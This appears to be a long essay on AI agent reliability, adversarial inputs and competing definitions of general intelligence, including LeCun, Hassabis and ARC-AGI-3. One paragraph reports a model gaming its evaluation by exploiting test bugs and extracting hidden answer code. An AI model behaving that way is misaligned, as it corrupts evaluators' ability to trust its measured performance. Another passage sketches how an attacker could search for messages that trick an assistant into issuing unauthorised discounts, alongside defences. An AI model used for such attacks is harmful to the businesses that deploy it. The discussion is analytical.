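An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent that succeeds at a task today will succeed at the same task tomorrow. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that Agent S3, a system that operates a computer through GPT-5, solved about 78 per cent of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36 per cent in all ten, so it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about 42 per cent of tasks. Someone who watched one successful demonstration could easily overestimate how often the agent works.

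More recently, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly in all five attempts on AA-AnalystAgent, a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) doesn't give the model's average accuracy, so it is unclear how many of the other questions the model sometimes got right. The two tests are too different to show how much consistency has improved.

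Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and calculated an agent's consistency on it as

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2,$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of successful runs. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the formula measures whether the result is repeatable, not whether it is right.

Consistency was low for all 15 models, which ranged from early 2024 releases to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Over the two years, accuracy rose considerably, but the overall reliability score improved only a little. Progress was moderate on τ-bench and almost zero on GAIA, a set of general tasks such as finding information on the web.

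Error rates still fell, since higher accuracy means a lower error rate. The reliability score combines consistency, robustness and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. An agent also loses points if it reaches the right answer by a different route or at a different cost each time. That may matter to an auditor, but probably not to a customer who wants a thread diameter. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures is subjective and that two benchmarks cover only a narrow range of work. Their results are stronger evidence about repeatability than about the error rate on any particular job.

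### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Random testing can miss an input on which a model fails every time. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, which could write code for complex fluid simulations, miscalculated 127 × 82 and could not tell whether the string 11000 contains an odd or even number of ones. The paper proposes measuring a "zero-error horizon", the problem size up to which a model makes no errors, because average accuracy hides such failures. If a machine's normal status code is 11000, an operator who uses the model to check the code's parity will meet this error every day.

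An attacker can make a rare error common. Suppose the parts assistant can issue discount codes, and one message in a million makes it issue a code that it shouldn't. If ordinary customers send 1,000 messages a day, this happens about once every three years. An attacker who sends three million random messages has a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. The attacker can then reuse that message or share it. A search guided by the assistant's replies would probably need far fewer attempts.

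Random variation in the replies offers little protection against repeated attempts. If a message produces the wrong code 1 per cent of the time, sending it 300 times gives a 95 per cent chance of getting the wrong code at least once.

In this situation, the relevant quantity is the error rate on the worst permitted input,

$$\max_{s}\ \Pr[h(s)\ \text{is wrong}],$$

instead of an average over the input distribution. A clean test on 3,000 ordinary questions provides no bound on it. Rabanser and colleagues exclude adversarial attacks from their measurements, and Suzuki and colleagues' result about improbable errors assumes that questions come from the same distribution as the training data. An attacker's messages do not.

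Even one failing input therefore matters in practice here. The diagonal theorems do not establish whether one exists for a particular function such as the discount policy.

A model can also exploit weaknesses in this way. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the tests instead of solving the tasks. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup, and the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. A marking program that rarely accepts a wrong answer from an honest attempt can fail much more often when a model looks for its flaws.

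The manufacturer can reduce the risk by limiting what users can enter. If a form accepts only the 40,000 listed part numbers and the system always gives the same reply to the same number, an engineer can test every possible input. Free text allows too many inputs to test them all, but limiting the number of attempts slows a search for messages that cause errors, and staff can block the ones already known. For discounts, the strongest protection is a separate program that checks each code against the customer's account before issuing it. If that program is correct, no message to the model can produce an unauthorised discount.

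## Whether general problem solving is a coherent target

A parts assistant that accepts only 40,000 part numbers is easy to test because it does so little, but developers of general chatbots want a single system that can handle nearly any request. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models will inevitably hallucinate "if used as general problem solvers", and they later limit the claim to models "trained only with input-output pairs". How much this matters to a chatbot developer depends on how wide a range of problems a general problem solver has to handle.

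### The General Problem Solver

The phrase "general problem solving" goes back to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began developing in 1957. The program compared the current situation with the goal and looked for an action that would reduce the difference. If something prevented that action, removing the obstacle became a new goal. In the Towers of Hanoi, for example, the largest disk has to reach the last peg, but smaller disks lie on top of it, so the program first works on moving those away.

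Newell, Shaw and Simon called the program general because it kept the method separate from the knowledge of any particular task. A person had to supply the objects, the permitted moves and a table of which moves reduced which differences. By 1969, George Ernst and Newell had applied a version of it to eleven kinds of problem, which is far short of every computable function.

Xu and colleagues use the phrase much more strictly. Their list of tasks on which models must err includes "Solving all Computable Problems", and they give Theorem 3 as the reason. Theorem 3 rules out this kind of universal competence for any computable model that learns only from examples.

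People who want a general system may have a weaker standard in mind. One such standard is average competence, which means performing well on a weighted average over a large class of functions. Another is broad learning ability, which means being able to learn a wide range of the tasks people care about, acceptably well and with a reasonable amount of experience. The diagonal theorems don't rule out either. A model that fails on a function constructed to defeat it can still have an excellent average, and it can still learn bookkeeping, Portuguese and chess.

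However, a goal that a theorem doesn't rule out can still be too vague to pursue. An average over "the tasks people care about" is undefined until someone lists those tasks and decides how to weight them.

### When every function counts equally

The obvious choice is to give every function the same weight. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 shows that no learner can then beat any other on inputs it hasn't seen. (It is a relative of the statistical theorem of the same name, which concerns how many examples a learner needs.)

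Suppose a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no answer to every input except two. Four functions fit everything it has seen. The table shows the share of the two unseen inputs that each of two learners gets wrong.

| True answers to the unseen inputs | Learner that predicts yes, yes | Learner that predicts yes, no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 0 | 1/2 |
| Yes, no | 1/2 | 0 |
| No, yes | 1/2 | 1 |
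| No, no | 1 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Any prediction about an unseen input is right for two of the four functions, so every learner has an average accuracy of one half on unseen inputs. That includes a learner that tosses a coin and one that always predicts the opposite of the pattern in the examples. More examples don't help, because when the functions are weighted equally, the known answers contain no information about the unknown ones.

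The usual reply is that real tasks are not spread evenly over all possible functions. Suppose the parts manufacturer launches a range of four washers, and the first two are stainless steel. Suppose also that half of its ranges use one material throughout, equally often steel or something else, and that in the other half each part is equally likely to be steel or not. The chance that the third washer is steel is then 5 in 6. A learner that predicts steel for the remaining two washers is wrong one time in six on average, while a learner that predicts another material is wrong five times in six.

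This reply is convincing, but it rests on experience, because no theorem guarantees that future tasks will resemble current ones. Bowen Xu makes the same point about open worlds.

Equal weights are also a strange choice for the functions in Xu and colleagues' theorems, because there are infinitely many computable functions and infinitely many equal weights can't add up to one. Wolpert's weighting can be extended to infinitely many yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin for each answer, but with probability one this produces a function that no program can compute. Any weighting of the computable functions that does add up to one has to favour some over others, so Wolpert's theorem gives no reason to doubt that a learner can do well on average over them.

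### Weighting tasks by simplicity

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a weighting in 2007 that favours simple tasks. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game or a customer asking questions. The agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

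Here $\pi$ is the agent, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $\mu$, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

Under this measure, a hostile function by itself barely lowers a model's score. The obvious program for an environment that rewards the function's answers has to contain the model that the function defeats. If that model takes up a gigabyte, the environment has a weight of roughly $2^{-8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, unless a much shorter program produces the same behaviour.

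No computable agent can achieve the maximum score, because the ideal agent, which Hutter calls AIXI, is not computable. But if there are finitely many possible actions and observations, then for any margin, however small, some computable agent scores within that margin of the maximum. As with Suzuki and colleagues' rote memoriser, a finite table is enough. Nearly all the weight belongs to finitely many environments, nearly all the reward arrives within finitely many steps, and the table can list a good action for every situation that can occur in that time. Nobody could build such a table, but its existence shows that "nearly the best possible average" is a consistent goal.

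The first of two well-known objections is that nobody can calculate the score, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Finding a short program for an environment only shows that $K$ is at most that program's length. Proving that no shorter program works would require knowing what every shorter program does, including those that may run forever. Researchers can approximate the score by sampling environments, but the result then depends on which environments they sample.

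The other objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language or, formally, on the reference machine. Suppose there are only three environments. Agent A earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the others. Agent B earns half the reward in the first and the full reward in the other two.

| Reference machine | Program lengths in bits | Score of agent A | Score of agent B |
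|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 2, 5, 10 | 0.250 | 0.157 |
| Machine 2 | 10, 5, 2 | 0.001 | 0.282 |

The measure can rank agent A above agent B when defined with one machine, and B above A when defined with another. The shortest equivalent programs for any two machines differ in length by at most a fixed amount, because a translator lets one machine run the other's programs. This difference is negligible for very long programs, but the measure gives most of its weight to short ones, where a few bits are decisive. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed that the measure is entirely subjective in this respect, because the choice of machine can make a capable agent look poor and a poor one look capable.

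Average competence is thus a coherent target once somebody has chosen how much weight each task gets, which mathematics alone doesn't determine. A developer may prefer to weight tasks by how often customers ask for them, even if a complicated tax return then counts more than a simple game that nobody plays.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In 2019, François Chollet objected that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can buy it with training data. A look-up table that answers 40,000 questions about parts is highly skilled and not at all intelligent. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. Leaving out several weights, a task that the system learns to a given standard contributes

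$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

to its score. Generalisation difficulty is how much the task demands beyond what the training examples already show. Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system had from the start, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. The look-up table scores zero because every question it can answer is one it has stored.

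Suppose that two assistants learn to sort complaints into categories equally well, one from 20 examples and the other from 10,000. The first seems far more intelligent, unless its developer had already trained it on a million complaints from a competitor. In that case it started with a great deal of prior knowledge, and the second may be the more intelligent one. Someone who sees only the two final scores can't tell which is more intelligent.

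Chollet's exact definitions also use program lengths, so they have the same computability problem as Legg and Hutter's. His practical substitute was ARC, a set of puzzles with small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a transformation, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas, such as counting and symmetry, which limits how much prior knowledge can help.

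Which tasks to include is again a choice. Chollet concentrates on tasks within human reach and calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense". People later quarrelled publicly over that qualification.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In late 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He had made the same objection in a Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, and said there that Meta preferred the name "advanced machine intelligence" to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

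LeCun's main example was chess. He said humans are bad at it because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible continuations. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers could do calculus decades ago while robots still can't do what any cat can.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the tasks it learns from, because of the no-free-lunch theorem. But he considered the brain general in theory. He said that a general system's architecture, like a Turing machine, can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at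 all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun's examples show that people are far from the best possible at many things. A person can still learn chess, law and plumbing without being the best possible at any of them, so the examples aren't evidence against broad learning ability. They do refute the idea that human intelligence is universal, but Hassabis doesn't hold that view.

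Hassabis's theoretical argument is weaker than it looks, because it depends on what "learning" means. If it means becoming right about every input from examples alone, the claim is false, because Theorem 3 applies to every computable learner, including a brain if brains are computable. If a low error rate is enough, Suzuki and colleagues' theorem supports him, but only with impractically large amounts of data. If "data" can include a full set of instructions, the claim is true but unimpressive, since a 1980s home computer with enough extra memory can also follow any instructions, and nobody calls that computer generally intelligent.

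Time matters as well. A person with enough paper could play as well as a chess program by doing its calculations by hand, but if the program examines ten million positions per move and each takes the person a minute, one move takes 19 years. Hassabis's remark about hunter-gatherers is the better argument, because it concerns what people have learned in ordinary lifetimes, far outside the conditions in which their brains evolved.

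LeCun and three colleagues answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny having confused the two terms and say that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they doubt, a person with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

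That is true if one counts functions, but counting gives every function equal weight, as Wolpert's theorem does. Nearly all functions are tables of values with no pattern, which nobody needs to learn.

The disagreement about facts is small. Hassabis accepts that finite systems specialise, and Goldfeder and colleagues write that humans can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". In January 2026, both men also thought current systems fell well short of human intelligence. Fortune (2026) quotes Hassabis at Davos calling them "nowhere near" human-level AGI. The remaining dispute is over whether "general" is the right word and, more usefully, over what developers should build.

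### The case for specialised systems

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether the system must already be able to do a task or only be able to learn it, and by which tasks count (anything at all, anything humans can do, or only the important part of either). They then require a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and find that no prominent definition is all three.

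They think definitions that cover everything computable are not feasible. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem and also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero.

The second argument assumes that the system uses separate and roughly equal amounts of energy for each task. It could instead use half its energy on the most important task, a quarter on the next, and so on. More importantly, one skill can serve infinitely many tasks. A short routine for addition works for every pair of numbers, so a system doesn't need to set aside energy for 14159 + 26535 in particular. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that no system can be perfect at everything computable, but the diagonal theorem is a better reason than either of their two arguments. Legg and Hutter's definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues put in this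 category, doesn't require perfection.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent because human abilities aren't general. This is an objection to the label, because a company that wants a system with the abilities of an educated adult has a clear goal, whatever anyone calls it. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field, since people who think of humans as general may end up only imitating humans. That is a fair warning about research priorities, but it doesn't make the goal incoherent.

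They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. Emphasising learning rather than a fixed list of skills seems sensible. They acknowledge that Chollet's definition is close to theirs.

The proposal has trouble with its own three tests, though. "Any task humans can do" is at least as broad as several definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues reject, and the paper's abstract has a narrower version that covers only important tasks. The broad version is also impossible to meet if taken literally, because no system can beat a person who plays noughts and crosses perfectly. Speed of adaptation is hard to measure too. If one system learns Portuguese in a day and welding in a year, and another does the reverse, which one adapts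 faster depends on how much each skill counts. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to define a task's usefulness and call the question largely separate from their argument, but without an answer there is no single speed to measure.

Their practical argument is stronger. AlphaFold made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because it was built for that one problem. Training a single network on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them, if the tasks compete for the same capacity. They conclude that a system that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry is unlikely to predict protein shapes as well as a specialist system.

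However, the paper allows that a broad system may keep up with specialised ones if it develops specialised parts of its own. Many large models already send each query to a subset of their parameters, and the paper counts this as specialisation. This exception makes it hard to see what result could count against the claim, because a general system that beat every specialist would be taken to contain specialised parts. The paper also recommends self-supervised learning, in which a system first learns from large amounts of unlabelled data, as a way to acquire generic knowledge. This is an argument for starting broad and specialising later.

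It also repeats LeCun's argument that a model writing one token at a time becomes exponentially less likely to stay right as its output grows. With a million error-free moves, Meyerson and colleagues showed that a system built around such a model can avoid this by correcting errors at every step.

The two approaches conflict little for the parts manufacturer. A look-up program is the best possible specialist for thread diameters, but it can't read a complaint in Portuguese with a photograph of a broken bolt. A broad model can read the complaint and pass the part number to the look-up program. Goldfeder and colleagues likewise suggest combining specialists into larger systems. Whether the combined system counts as general depends on whether one looks at its parts or the whole.

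### Matching an educated adult

Other researchers define a general target by comparison with people and accept that it is a human one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper bases its list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of tests on people, and divides the list into ten areas worth 10 per cent each. The table gives each model's points out of 10.

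| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This target is feasible because educated adults already meet it, and anyone can check whether a system does by giving it the tasks. It covers mental abilities but not physical skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it doesn't directly predict how many jobs AI will automate. Avoiding hallucination is part of the area "retrieving long-term memories". Educated adults also misremember things, so a system can meet this standard and still make errors. The diagonal theorems therefore don't rule out meeting it.

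The total depends on the weights, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. If knowledge, reading and mathematics counted double, GPT-5 would score 66 per cent. If working memory, memory storage and speed counted double, it would score 49 per cent. The weights change how far away the target seems but not the target itself, because a system with full marks in every area scores 100 per cent under any weighting.

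The choice of areas and the pass mark in each remain matters of judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose how to adapt the tests to machines, although the theory of human abilities predates the debate about AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, rates their definition highly because it has a long history of test construction behind it and specifies exactly whom machines are compared with, but notes that it doesn't state whether a system has to use its abilities on its own initiative or only when prompted.

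Hassabis set a higher standard in February 2026, when he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including creativity and long-term planning, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*. As a test, he suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes another version, in which the model's knowledge ends before 1901 and it has to reproduce Einstein's 1905 papers.

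Passing either version would be striking evidence of originality, but the test is a poor measure of generality. Almost everyone who has ever lived would fail it, and a system that passed might still be unable to plan a delivery route. The test makes more sense as a check for the full range of human abilities, including the rarest, than as a measure of breadth.

### Evidence from the models of 2026

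The most direct recent evidence about learning unfamiliar tasks comes from ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's puzzles. It puts a system into small game-like environments where it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50 per cent, according to a revised edition of the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent.

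On 3 September, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each was measured with a different harness, the software that shows a model what has happened in the test and passes on its actions.

| Harness | Score of GPT-6 Astra | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.7% | The same for every company's model |
| Provider Adapter | 99.9% | Includes features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context |

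The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) stresses that the difference isn't progress over time. The context matters because a game can take many turns, and a model that loses its record of a rule has to discover the rule again.

The 62.7 per cent score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, since a better harness might have helped them too. The 99.9 per cent score is more relevant to whether anyone can build a system that learns these games, because customers also use the model together with the software around it. If OpenAI had designed the features specifically for this test, the higher score would be weaker evidence of how Astra performs on other tasks. OpenAI says Astra saturates the benchmark, while the ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

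Even the lower score is a large change in six months, and it makes it hard to argue that current models can only repeat their training data. But the score doesn't measure learning efficiency in Chollet's sense, because outsiders don't know how many similar games were in Astra's training data. The games also give quick feedback and have definite solutions, unlike much of the work people do.

Evidence from other tasks is much less even. In February 2026, Hassabis described the systems of the time as "jagged intelligences" that could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still make elementary mistakes on questions phrased in a certain way. He also said they couldn't continue learning after deployment or plan coherently over long periods. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, was more optimistic. In May, The Decoder reported him as saying that models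 were strong at code and mathematics and that their reasoning was becoming steadily more general.

Later results support both descriptions. The time horizons METR measures have grown quickly, but OpenAI's agents are still far better at some kinds of research than at others. Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years, according to 程's account of an October interview, but he still regards high scores on fixed test sets as optimisation for narrow tasks.

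Expressing generality as one number hides this unevenness. A system that succeeds 99 per cent of the time on nine tasks and never on a tenth averages 89 per cent, about the same as a system that succeeds 89 per cent of the time on all ten. A company that needs only the nine tasks should choose the first system. The second may be useless to it if an error rate of 11 per cent is too high for all nine.

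Broad learning ability would not end hallucination either. With its best harness, GPT-6 Astra almost completed ARC-AGI-3, yet it still scores far from perfect on Artificial Analysis's index of factual reliability. A player can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by experimenting, but can't learn a stranger's birthday that way.
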